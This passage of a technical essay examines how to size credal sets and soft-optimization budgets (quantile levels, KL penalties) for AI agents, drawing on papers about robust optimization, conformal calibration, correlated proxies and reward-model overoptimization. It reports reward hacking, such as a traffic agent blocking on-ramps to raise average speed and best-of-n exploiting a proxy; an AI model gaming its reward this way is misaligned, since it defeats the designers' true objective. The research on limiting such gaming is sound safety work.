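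Rigter's thesis also describes a way to reduce over-conservatism without changing α. A standard method for optimising CVaR over several steps keeps planning for the worst outcome even after good luck has taken the agent out of the bad share of cases that CVaR measures. At that point many policies give the same CVaR, so the agent can switch to the one with the best expected value, as long as its total cost can't exceed the threshold where the bad share begins. A designer could use a similar tie-break with maximin.

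### Fixing a target instead of a width

*Robust satisficing* reverses the question. The designer names a value τ that would be good enough, and the agent picks the action that guarantees it over the widest set:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\ \max\Big\{w:\ \min_{\nu\in\kappa_w}\mathbb{E}_\nu[r\mid a]\ge\tau\Big\}$$

Here κ_w is the credal set of width w. With a target of 3, the routine job is good enough for every s up to 0.02, the ambitious job up to 0.0125 and the shortcut up to 0.0035, so the agent does the routine job. It does the ambitious job if the target is between 4 and 7.5, and tries the shortcut if the target is between 7.5 and 10. (In another version of the rule, the agent may miss the target by an amount that grows with a model's distance from the best guess, and it minimises the rate of growth.)

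If the target τ is zero or less, waiting meets it at every width and the agent waits. With any reachable target above zero, the agent never waits, so the designer can rule out paralysis by choosing one. But the rule gives the designer no way to judge whether that choice is wise. With a target of 3, the agent still does the routine job if s is really 0.08, and loses 3 on average.

Many designers can state a target more easily than a width. A company may know that its servers must earn at least 3 per job to be worth running, but be unable to justify a limit on s. The calculation also gives the largest width at which the target is still met, here 0.02, and the designer still has to judge whether that is enough.

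### Changing course after looking

All these rules have to handle new evidence, and rules that use a set can do so strangely. Suppose the server agent knows that the routine job fails exactly 2 per cent of the time, so the job is worth 3. Before starting, the agent looks at a warning light but has no idea how the light relates to failures or how often it comes on.

In some models in the set, the light comes on only before failures, and in others only before successes. The chance of failure could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, whether the light is on or off. A maximin agent that updates each model by Bayes' rule therefore waits whatever it sees, although beforehand it would have preferred to do the job whatever it saw. Minimax regret has the same problem. With only these two actions, always doing the job is the best fixed plan before the agent looks, with a largest regret of 1.9. After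 it looks, doing the job has a largest regret of 95, and waiting has a largest regret of only 5.

Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, analyse this time inconsistency for maximin, which they express as minimising the worst expected loss. In their example, an agent predicts a variable that equals 1 with probability 2/3, after seeing a second variable whose relationship to the first is unknown. The best plan in advance is to predict 1 whatever the agent sees, which is wrong a third of the time. But after updating on either observation, the agent tosses a fair coin instead and is wrong half the time.

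Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by imagining an opponent who chooses a model from the credal set. The opponent must choose before the observation if the agent plans in advance, but can wait for the observation if the agent plans afterwards. If the credal set is rectangular and every observation is possible under all its models, the two problems have the same solutions, so the inconsistency disappears.

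In the server example, this remedy brings the paralysis back. To make the set rectangular, the designer has to add every combination of a frequency for the light and a chance of failure after each signal. The overall failure rate, previously fixed at 2 per cent, could then be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so the agent chooses to wait even before it looks at the light. The designer could instead keep the original set and have the agent follow the plan it made in advance, which here means ignoring the light.

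## Can the width of a credal set be tied to measured model error?

The β and α rules depend on the prior weight of the true model, which nobody knows. A designer who can run the real task many times could instead base the credal set's width on how far sample frequencies tend to be from the true probabilities, which statisticians know roughly.

### A radius from a sample

Take a server job that can end in five ways, from finishing early to losing data, and suppose that technicians have run it n times, each run independent of the others. The observed frequencies P̂ are the best-guess model. The credal set contains every distribution Q over the five outcomes that is close enough to them:

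$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat P\,\|\,Q)\le r$$

When Q is the true distribution, 2n times this divergence approximately follows a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of outcomes. That product is below 9.49 about 95 per cent of the time, so a set of radius r = 9.49/(2n) has about a 95 per cent chance of containing Q. The radius is 0.047 for 100 runs and 0.0047 for 1,000.

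A designer can't tell from those numbers how cautious the agent will be. Ma, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint*, show that for a small radius, an action's worst-case expected value is approximately

$$\text{mean}-\sqrt{2r\times\text{variance}}$$

with both the mean and the variance taken from the best-guess model. Putting in r = 9.49/(2n) gives the mean minus 3.08 standard errors, where a standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n. The deduction grows with the number of outcomes that the designer distinguishes:

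| Possible outcomes | Radius at n = 1,000 | Standard errors deducted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0019 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 0.0047 | 3.08 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 5.49 |
| 100 | 0.062 | 11.10 |

Describing the same job in more detail therefore makes the agent more cautious, even if the extra detail is irrelevant to what the job earns. This is a serious problem for an agent whose world model has thousands of possible outcomes.

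Ma and colleagues also translate a radius into a tolerance for loss. In an investing example, a radius of 0.01 has the same effect as allowing at most a 2 per cent chance of losing more than 13 per cent. This may help a designer who knows how much risk is acceptable, but the 2 per cent is a probability under the best-guess model, so it doesn't measure how wrong that model is.

Many recent papers use the *Wasserstein distance* instead of KL. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so a set built with it can include unobserved outcomes near the observed ones. The standard sample-based radius shrinks very slowly as data grows when many quantities are uncertain. Under the formula in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026), halving the radius with ten uncertain quantities takes about 1,000 times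 as much data.

### Covering one decision instead of the whole distribution

All of these sets are designed to contain the true distribution, but a maximin agent needs less than that. Its worst-case value for the chosen action must be no higher than the action's true expected value. The set therefore only has to contain one model, even an inaccurate one, under which the action does at least as badly on average as it really would.

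For an action fixed in advance, the simplest case, this cuts the radius to 3.84/(2n), however many outcomes there are. The 3.84 comes from a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, because an action's expected value is a single number. The smaller radius relies on Henry Lam's proof, in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016), that the true value lies between the set's lowest and highest values exactly when a likelihood-ratio statistic is below 3.84. The agent then deducts 1.96 standard errors from its estimate, so its worst case is close to the bottom of an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval.

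The size of the set can determine whether the agent does a job. If 100 runs of the job earned 2.5 on average with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 1. A set that covers all five outcomes gives the job a worst-case value of about −0.6, so the agent waits. The smaller set gives it a worst-case value of about 0.5, so the agent does the job.

However, agents usually choose an action after seeing the data, and the action that looks best is more likely to be one whose sample was lucky. A simple correction divides the 5 per cent chance of error among the candidate actions. With four actions, the radius becomes 6.24/(2n), which is still well below the 9.49/(2n) needed to cover all five outcomes. With more than about 24 actions, the correction requires a larger radius than covering all five outcomes, which protects every action at once.

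A Bayesian guarantee avoids this correction because it is a probability given the observed data. If the prior is sound, the guarantee holds for whichever action the agent picks after seeing the data. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (Gupta, 2015) studies decisions subject to a constraint on an unknown distribution, such as a limit on how often a shop runs out of stock. With a lot of data, there is a smallest convex set that gives such a guarantee for a given class of constraints, and Gupta proves that sets built from confidence regions are necessarily much larger. In the five-outcome example, the posterior for an action's expected value is close to normal when n is large, and a one-sided 95 per cent guarantee requires deducting only 1.64 standard errors.

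*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) applies the idea to agents that move between states, using Bayesian inference to choose both the size and the position of each set. Only models that are bad for the agent affect its decision, so the set needn't be centred on the best guess. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018) reports that Bayesian sets gave much tighter estimates of a policy's safe return than standard methods that assume nothing about the distribution. Some of that gain comes from the prior, so a designer with a bad prior can't count on it.

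### Setting the radius with held-out data

A designer can also set the radius empirically, by testing candidates on data that the agent didn't learn from. For each task, the agent states a worst-case result, which Guo calls a *certificate*. The certificate holds if the true expected result is at least as good. The designer can choose the smallest radius whose certificates hold on 95 per cent of held-out tasks. Guo proves that this radius is never larger than the one needed for the credal set to contain the true distribution equally often. But it is valid only for the task on which the designer tested it, so the designer has to calibrate it again if the score or the available actions change.

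*Split-conformal calibration* gives a guarantee for finite samples. It needs T earlier tasks for which somebody can work out how far the best-guess model was from the truth, such as simulated tasks:

1. Train a predictor of the model's error on separate tasks.
2. For each of the T calibration tasks, subtract the predicted error from the actual error.
3. Sort these differences and take number ⌈0.95(T + 1)⌉, counting from the smallest. With 99 tasks, this is the 95th.
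4. On a new task, set the radius to the predicted error plus this difference, or to zero if the sum is negative.

The resulting set contains the truth at least 95 per cent of the time if the new task is *exchangeable* with the calibration tasks, meaning that the tasks were equally likely to come in any order. This holds even if the predictor is poor, though a poor predictor makes the radius larger. The rule needs at least 19 calibration tasks for 95 per cent coverage and at least 999 for 99.9 per cent. With fewer tasks, it returns an infinite radius.

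The guarantee is an average over tasks, and Guo's experiments show how much that average can hide. In one of them, a seller chooses how much to stock before knowing the demand. Each unsold item costs 1 and each missed sale costs 4. Another experiment chooses investment portfolios from simulated returns. The target in both was 95 per cent:

| How Guo set the radius | Stock: sets with the truth | Stock: regret | Portfolio: sets with the truth | Portfolio: regret |
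|---|---|---|---|---|
| By resampling the data, around the observed frequencies | 91.1% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.0033 |
| Learned, without correction | 95.6% | 1.22 | 80.9% | 0.0033 |
| Learned, with conformal correction | 95.5% | 1.22 | 95.3% | 0.0033 |
| Fixed | 99.1% | 1.22 | 100% | 0.0033 |

The conformal rule met its target overall in the stocking task, but its coverage ranged from 84 to 98 per cent across combinations of demand type and sample size. It did worst with small samples with contaminated data, where a designer would most want protection.

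Better coverage didn't improve the decisions. In the stocking task, the radius adds 4 times its size to the worst-case cost of every stock level, so it can't affect which level is best. It would matter if the seller could also close the shop, just as the server agent has the option to wait. Sets centred on the observed frequencies missed the truth more often, but their centre led to stocking decisions with lower regret.

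In the portfolio task, the sets from resampling never contained the truth, yet their certificates held every time. This is the paper's clearest evidence that an agent's certificates can hold even when its credal set doesn't contain the truth. The coverage figure of 0 per cent is inexact, because Guo had to approximate the distance between distributions. In a small check against exact calculations, the approximation was off by about 25 per cent on average.

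A system can also learn the centre and the radius together. Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained a neural network to output possible stock returns and a radius that changes with market conditions. The training penalised forecasting errors, poor calibration, large radii and weak investment results. Over 515 trading days, investing with the learned radius returned 26.3 per cent a year, compared with 27.5 per cent for one fixed radius around the same forecasts. The learned radius was about a third smaller on average, but only 76 per cent of outcomes fell within it, against a target of 90 per cent.

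When Guo removed the calibration penalty, the radius shrank to 1, nothing fell within it, and the portfolio lost 10.6 per cent a year. Removing the training on investment results hardly changed anything. One test period isn't enough to establish which rule earns more, but the lack of coverage shows that a radius tuned for performance can't be assumed to measure error.

A calibrated radius can also mislead if the designer measures the wrong thing. In *Which Directions Matter?*, Chumpitaz-Flores, Duong and colleagues (2026) build a set from a short list of directions in which conditions may deviate from the forecast, and limit the total deviation to the radius. They score each observed deviation by how far it goes in its worst direction, then set the radius to a high percentile of the scores. Their guarantee holds even if the designer chose the directions after looking at the data. With two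 directions chosen from ten, 1,000 samples and a 10 per cent limit on exceedances, the radius is the 96th percentile of the scores instead of the 90th.

But the theorem limits how often the *score* exceeds the radius, not how often the deviation falls outside the set. For example, if one direction represents a slow disc and another a slow network, and each delays a job by an hour, the score is one hour. That doesn't exceed a radius of one hour, yet the set with that radius allows only one hour of delay in total, so it excludes this two-hour delay.

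A single radius may also be too blunt because an imagined opponent can use the whole Wasserstein budget in one region, producing distributions that are very unlikely to have generated the data. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026) point this out in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They divide the outcomes into regions with separate budgets, and calibrate the budgets until the set reaches a chosen coverage on a class of test distributions. The designer must again decide which distributions to include in that class, and the method doesn't yet have a finite-sample guarantee.

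### Models that the data can't rule out

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent size a credal set by asking which models would be hard to tell apart from the reference model with the available data. Imagine a test that computes how probable the data are under the reference model and under an alternative, then picks whichever makes them more probable. The *detection-error probability* is the average of two error rates:

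$$p=\tfrac12\Pr(\text{test picks the alternative}\mid\text{reference is true})+\tfrac12\Pr(\text{test picks the reference}\mid\text{alternative is true})$$

When the two models are almost identical, p is close to 0.5, as for a coin toss, and it falls toward 0 as the data become better able to separate them. The designer chooses a threshold and keeps the alternative models whose p is at least that high. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015), which models investors who distrust their own model of a country's economy, uses a threshold of 0.2 taken from earlier work. The worst-case model in that paper has a p of 0.313 with 74 observations, so it is kept.

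Suppose the reference model gives a routine job on the servers a 1 per cent chance of failing, and 100 jobs will be available to test the model. If an alternative model puts the chance at 5 per cent, the test selects the alternative when three or more jobs fail. The test wrongly selects the alternative 7.9 per cent of the time when the reference model is true, and wrongly selects the reference model 11.8 per cent of the time when the alternative is true. The average of these error rates, p, is 0.099, so a threshold of 0.2 excludes the alternative from the credal set. If the alternative puts the chance at 3 per cent, the test selects it when two or more jobs fail. The error rates are then 26.4 and 19.5 per cent, and p is 0.23, so this alternative stays in the set.

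The threshold of 0.2 admits failure probabilities up to about 3.5 per cent with 100 jobs and about 1.6 per cent with 1,000. At either width, the maximin agent from the earlier example does the routine job. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 with 100 jobs widens the set, raising its upper limit to just under 5 per cent, which is almost the point at which that agent stops doing the job.

For large samples, a model that is d standard errors from the reference has a p of Φ(−d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This puts the different rules on one scale:

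| What the designer fixes | Radius | Distance at the edge, in standard errors | Detection-error probability at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection error of 0.2 | 2.83/(2n) | 1.68 | 0.20 |
| 95% coverage of one action's value | 3.84/(2n) | 1.96 | 0.16 |
| 95% coverage of five outcomes | 9.49/(2n) | 3.08 | 0.06 |

The scale makes a radius easier to interpret, but the detection rule doesn't measure the model's error. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018), which uses a version of the rule, notes that its calibration doesn't depend on the observed sample. The width in the server example would be the same whether the 100 jobs produced no failures or ten. Ten failures would be very strong evidence against the reference model, but the designer would have to notice this and replace the model.

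*Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* also differs from Hansen and Sargent in which models it tests. Hansen and Sargent apply the test to the worst-case model for a particular decision, whereas the 2018 paper requires every model in the set to be hard to detect, whatever the decision. A designer can therefore compare several agents against the same set.

### Model error that more data doesn't remove

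Each sample-based radius shrinks as n grows, because it measures the error due to a limited sample. Error in the form of the model doesn't shrink with more data. Ma and colleagues warn that if the designer assumes the wrong family of distributions, the confidence level attached to a radius may be meaningless.

Suppose a quarter of the servers are old, and jobs fail 3 per cent of the time on old servers and never on new ones. The world model has a single failure probability for all servers, so it learns the average, 0.75 per cent. After 1,000 jobs, the upper end of a 95 per cent interval is about 1.3 per cent, and a maximin agent with that width does the routine job. After 10,000 jobs, the upper end is 0.92 per cent, so the agent switches to the ambitious job, even though the model underestimates the failure rate on old servers by as much as before. On an old server, the ambitious job loses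 4 on average, while the routine job would have earned 2.

Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove the general version. If retraining makes a model converge to a wrong distribution, any radius that still covers the true distribution must stay at least as large as the distance between the two. A designer who wants coverage must then accept permanent caution, unless the model itself changes.

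Zhou and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and learn a correction from held-out data. For each held-out case, they record the percentile of the model's predicted distribution at which the real outcome fell. If the model were correct, 90 per cent of outcomes would fall below its 90th percentile. Suppose the model's 90th percentile for repairs to old servers is two hours, but only 70 per cent of those repairs finish within two hours. The correction then relabels two hours as the 70th percentile. They fit a curve that makes this correction across all percentiles and can differ between contexts, such as old and new servers. They then apply it to every distribution in the credal set, which changes the set's position and shape.

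For outcomes between two fixed limits a distance Δ apart, the corrected set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α if its radius is

$$\varepsilon=\Delta\left[r_n+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2m}}\right]$$

Here r_n bounds the error in the correction curve with probability at least 1 − α/2, and m is the number of random scenarios the optimizer uses. The second term is only computational. For power cuts lasting up to 48 hours, 1,000 random scenarios add about 2.2 hours to a 95 per cent radius. Replacing them with 1,000 evenly spaced percentiles reduces the addition to less than two minutes.

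The first term is harder to reduce. Zhou and colleagues give a simple construction that estimates the curve from past cases in similar contexts. Sampling error alone accounts for about 6.5 hours of the radius with 100 such cases, and about 2.1 hours with 1,000. This method removes the permanent error caused by a badly chosen family of models, but it requires an assumption about how similar the errors are in similar contexts, which the designer must supply as a limit on how fast the curve can change from one context to another.

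The experiments support the correction more than they support the guarantee. In one simulated problem the model was wrong only because the average had moved, and retraining became competitive with enough data. In three others the model had the wrong spread or tails, which retraining couldn't fix. The corrected sets had lower regret in these cases, with the largest advantage when extreme outcomes were rare. On records of power cuts in Indianapolis, the corrected sets had lower and steadier regret than either a fixed model or a repeatedly retrained one for most of the period from 2017 to 2024. But in all these tests Zhou and colleagues set the radii by validation, aiming for 90 per cent coverage of observed results, rather than with the formula. They say that such coverage isn't the same as containing the true distribution. Their method also handles only outcomes that a single number can describe.

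### Failures that nobody has sampled

Held-out data can't correct an error that never appears in them. Suppose the job that earned 2.5 on average over 100 runs also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure that costs 10,000. That risk lowers the job's true value by 10 per run, to about −7.5, but there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of the 100 runs includes a failure. Every distribution in Lam's set is a reweighting of observed outcomes, so if no failure was observed, they all give it zero probability. The agent then calculates a worst case of about 0.5 and does the job. The guarantee is supposed to fail 5 per cent of the time, but here it fails about 90 per cent of the time because the formula for the radius assumes a larger sample than this.

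If the designer thinks of the failure and adds it to the list of outcomes, the agent becomes extremely cautious instead. A KL set of radius r can give an unobserved outcome a probability of up to 1 − e^(−r). With r = 3.84/(2n) and 100 runs, this is 1.9 per cent, which lowers the worst case by about 190. The agent therefore waits, and will keep waiting for at least 7,700 runs even if none contains the failure. Waiting is right if the true probability is 1 in 1,000, but the agent would wait just as long if it were 1 in a million. Only knowledge from outside the sample, such as an engineer's analysis of what would have to go wrong, can distinguish these cases. The rules based on prior weights also need this knowledge, in the form of a prior.

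### Changes after deployment

Calibration on past tasks assumes that future tasks resemble them. In a further experiment in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, Guo deliberately broke this assumption for a conformally calibrated set with a 95 per cent target:

| Test condition | Sets with the truth | With an added safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the calibration data | 94.7% | 99.1% |
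| Unfamiliar low values | 91.0% | 97.6% |
| Unfamiliar high values | 76.2% | 95.6% |
| Model of the wrong form | 19.4% | 33.2% |

These figures use the same approximate distance as the portfolio results, but a fall from 95 to 19 per cent is too large to be due to the approximation. The safety margin restored coverage for unfamiliar inputs but did little when the model had the wrong form, so a designer can't rely on a single margin to cover both problems.

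An agent's choices may also cause a shift. The technicians' logs describe jobs that the technicians picked, but a maximin agent favours actions whose risks every model in its set underestimates. The model's average error may therefore be much smaller on the technicians' jobs than on the jobs the agent picks.

A rule that keeps adjusting the radius can recover from a change. Guo followed one simulated system through 1,500 steps, including an abrupt shift. A fixed conformal radius covered the truth at 59 per cent of the steps and never recovered. An adaptive rule, which widens the set after misses and narrows it when misses become rare, covered 95 per cent and recovered 123 observations after the shift. During those 123 observations, the agent was acting on a set that was too narrow, and it could learn this only from its mistakes. That may be acceptable when a mistake means one failed job,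 but not when a single mistake could destroy the company's backups.

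## Can a quantile level or KL budget be tied to measured error?

A credal set has to allow for errors in a world model's predictions, whereas a soft optimizer's quantile level or KL budget depends on other quantities. A designer could try to measure the harm that the base distribution already does, how closely the proxy follows the true objective, or the point at which more optimization starts to lower the true reward. Each measurement requires some data on the true reward. The designer usually collects this data before the agent's behaviour changes, so the estimate also has to remain valid after the change.

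### The harm that trusted behaviour does

The cost rule sets q no lower than the base distribution's average hidden cost divided by the cost the designer will tolerate. When harm is common, an ordinary log is enough to estimate that average. On the servers, with s = 0.01, an action drawn from the base distribution fails 0.96 per cent of the time. A log of 10,000 actions would contain about 96 failures, give or take 19, so the designer would know the failure rate to within about 20 per cent.

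A rare disaster may not appear in the log at all. Suppose each action causes one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a clean log of n actions is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives the largest p that the log leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a disaster costs L and the designer tolerates an average cost of C per decision, the cost rule becomes

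$$q\ \ge\ \frac{3}{n}\times\frac{L}{C}$$

Suppose that losing the customers' data costs 10,000 and the designer tolerates an average cost of 10, which amounts to one loss in every 1,000 decisions:

| Logged actions without a loss | Upper limit on the base loss rate | Smallest q |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | None is high enough |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
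| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.01 |

With fewer than 3,000 entries, the designer can't show from the log that the technicians are safe enough to imitate. Justifying a q-quantilizer takes 1/q times as much data as justifying plain imitation. A single loss in the log raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so with 10,000 entries the smallest q would be 0.47. If the agent quantilizes whole plans of 100 decisions, 10,000 entries without a loss make up only 100 plans, so the designer can't rule out a loss rate of 3 per cent per plan.

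This estimate stays valid when optimization changes the agent's behaviour, because the ceiling of 1/q holds whichever actions score highest on the proxy. The designer therefore needs the true costs of only the logged actions. But the log must include every disaster, even a data theft discovered months later. It must also represent the distribution the agent samples from. If the agent samples from a learned imitator of the technicians, disasters may be more frequent than they were in the technicians' own work.

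Carey's 2019 experiments were an early test of quantilizers, but not of any rule for choosing q. The simulators could supply the true score of a demonstration, but he tried a few fixed levels between 0.5 and 0.01 instead of deriving one from measured error. Lowering q raised the proxy score for the car and the hopping robot, as expected. In video pinball, the proxy score showed no clear trend, and the 380 demonstrations were too few to justify a small q. Even if nobody had trapped the ball in any of them, the true rate of trapping could still be 0.8 per cent, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then trap the ball in 79 per cent of its games.

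### A cap calibrated on the safe policy's losses

The cost rule has to assume that any action might carry the whole hidden cost. A designer with a log also knows which actions went wrong, and Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this to decide how far an agent may depart from a safe policy. They start with the safe policy, its logged losses, and an optimized policy that nobody has tested. They then limit each action's probability under the optimized policy to b times its probability under the safe one, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The log determines the cap b:

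1. Start with a cap so small that the agent simply follows the safe policy.
2. Weight each logged action by the factor by which the capped policy makes it more or less likely.
3. Average the logged losses with these weights, and include one imaginary action that has the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss.
4. If the average is within the designer's risk tolerance, raise the cap and repeat. Otherwise, go back to the last cap that passed.

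Searching upwards from the safe end and adding the imaginary loss are meant to correct for selection bias. Estimating the risk of many policies from the log and picking the boldest one that looked safe would favour policies whose estimated risk was too low by chance.

For a clean log of n actions, let R be the largest factor by which the capped policy raises any action's probability, so R corresponds to 1/q. The weights average about 1, so the imaginary action's share of the average is about R/(n + R). With 10,000 entries and a tolerance of one loss in 1,000, R can be about 10, or q = 0.1. On the same log, the zero-failure rule allowed q no lower than 0.3. That rule is stricter because it requires 95 per cent confidence, whereas the conformal method controls the average risk over all the logs the designer might have collected.

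For rare disasters, the conformal guarantee is weaker than this comparison suggests. If ρ is the tolerance and B the worst possible loss, Prinster and colleagues bound the agent's expected loss by

$$\rho+\max(\rho,\,B-\rho)\times\varepsilon$$

where ε measures how much the cap changes, in relative terms, when one log entry replaces another. With B = 1 and ρ = 0.001, an ε of just 1 per cent adds about 0.01, ten times the tolerance. In the example above, a single loss on an action with the largest weight would cut R from 10 to about 5, so a log with very few losses can make the cap quite unstable. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which the researchers had to approximate in practice.

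The experiments involved frequent, harmless failures. In one, a system chose which data points to learn from, and choosing certain points broke a constraint. The method kept violations at the target of 20 per cent on three datasets, and in some cases the system learned more accurately than it did without a cap. In another, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80 per cent of its proposals were soon invalid. Tolerances above 60 per cent slightly improved the final results, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. This is good evidence that the cap controls failures common enough to measure, but the experiments didn't test the method on failures that occur once in 1,000 decisions.

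The method needs logged losses and the probability that each policy gives to each action. It needs no true-reward data from the new policy, because the agent knows exactly how its behaviour will differ. Prinster and colleagues assume that the safe policy is already within the tolerance and that the situations the agent faces don't change.

### The correlation between proxy and true reward

A designer may not be able to list the losses but may have true scores for a sample of behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base the penalty on r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over what the base policy does. For a single decision, write U(π) and V(π) for the average proxy and true reward of policy π, and σ_U and σ_V for their standard deviations under the base distribution γ. If r is positive and π takes no action that is impossible under γ, then

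$$\frac{V(\pi)-V(\gamma)}{\sigma_V}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{U(\pi)-U(\gamma)}{\sigma_U}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\|\gamma)}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π(a)/γ(a) − 1 over the actions π takes. For a quantilizer whose cutoff falls between two actions, it is 1/q − 1, which is 9 at q = 0.1.

The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the standardised true reward and a remainder, which has variance 1 − r² under the base distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most that quantity's standard deviation times √χ². The square-root term in the formula is therefore the most the remainder can add to the proxy. Maximising this guarantee means maximising the proxy score minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_U√(1 − r²), so a measured r determines the penalty.

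The formula can also convert a correlation into a quantile level. If the proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the q with the highest guarantee is:

| Correlation r | Best q | Guaranteed gain, in standard deviations of true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 1 (imitation) | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.48 |

A proxy therefore has to be very accurate on ordinary behaviour before this guarantee permits strong optimization.

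On the servers, the correlation under the base distribution is 0.67. At q = 0.5 the formula guarantees an improvement of at least 0.73 over imitation, and the actual improvement is 1.86. At q = 0.1 it guarantees nothing. These figures depend on the shortcut, which the technicians take once in 100 actions. If a sample contains no shortcuts and otherwise matches the base distribution, the measured correlation is 0.96. The designer would then calculate a guaranteed improvement of about 2 at q = 0.1, but the actual improvement is 0.74. Measuring correlation doesn't avoid the problem of rare harm, because one unsampled action can account for most of the difference between proxy and true reward.

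For agents that act repeatedly, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there, which is similar to Kosoy's use of time spent in states. They prove that limiting the divergence of individual actions generally gives no such guarantee. In their diabetes simulator, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

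They trained agents in five environments. In the traffic simulator, for example, the proxy was average speed, and an agent without a penalty learned to block the on-ramps so that cars on the motorway could move freely. The median true rewards over five training runs were:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
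| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

(For the language model, each answer is a single decision, so penalising actions is the same as penalising states and actions.)

These results support the choice of penalty more than the rule for setting its coefficient. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of coefficients and reported the one with the best true reward, so the table doesn't show how an agent would have done with a coefficient calculated from a measured r.

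### Reward-model error and coverage

Let δ be the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward on answers from the base distribution. By the same inequality, the proxy's average error on a policy's answers is at most δ√(1 + χ²). This bound is δ/√q for a quantilizer and about δ√(n/2) for best-of-n when ties are negligible.

The divergence here measures poor *coverage*, meaning the base distribution gives little probability to the answers the new policy prefers. The designer has few true scores for such answers, so a small average error on the base distribution is weak evidence that the error on them is small.

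Suppose proxy scores are normal, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and δ is 0.2. Best-of-10 has an expected proxy score of 1.54 and an error of at most 0.46, which guarantees a true score of at least 1.08. The guarantee peaks at about 1.26, when n is around 35. At n = 1,000, the expected proxy score is 3.24, but the possible error is 4.47, so the guarantee is −1.23. The possible error grows as √n and the proxy score only as √(2 ln n), so a large enough n always makes the guarantee worthless. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Audrey Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when n is large.

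Like the correlation, δ requires true scores only for base behaviour, and the coverage term accounts for the change of policy. But δ is just as easy to underestimate. An answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and an error of 100 alone raises δ to 0.32, but a sample of 10,000 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of not including it.

### The point at which optimization starts to hurt

Another approach is to optimize in stages and watch the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did this with language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which the researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against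 each proxy and recorded the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β as constants fitted to each case, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The best-of-n curve peaks at a KL budget of α²/(4β²). At half that budget the agent gets 91 per cent of the maximum gain, at double it gets 83 per cent, and at four times it gets none. A designer who is unsure of the peak should therefore prefer a budget that is too small to one that is too large by the same factor.

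Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-60,000, at about 10 nats, and report that the fitted laws predicted the results accurately. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined later. A larger policy peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller one.

A KL budget measured with one training method doesn't carry over to another, since reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence and acted like stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings. They also expect the curves to stop holding if a model becomes able to deliberately manipulate its proxy.

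Their models are long obsolete, but later researchers have extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

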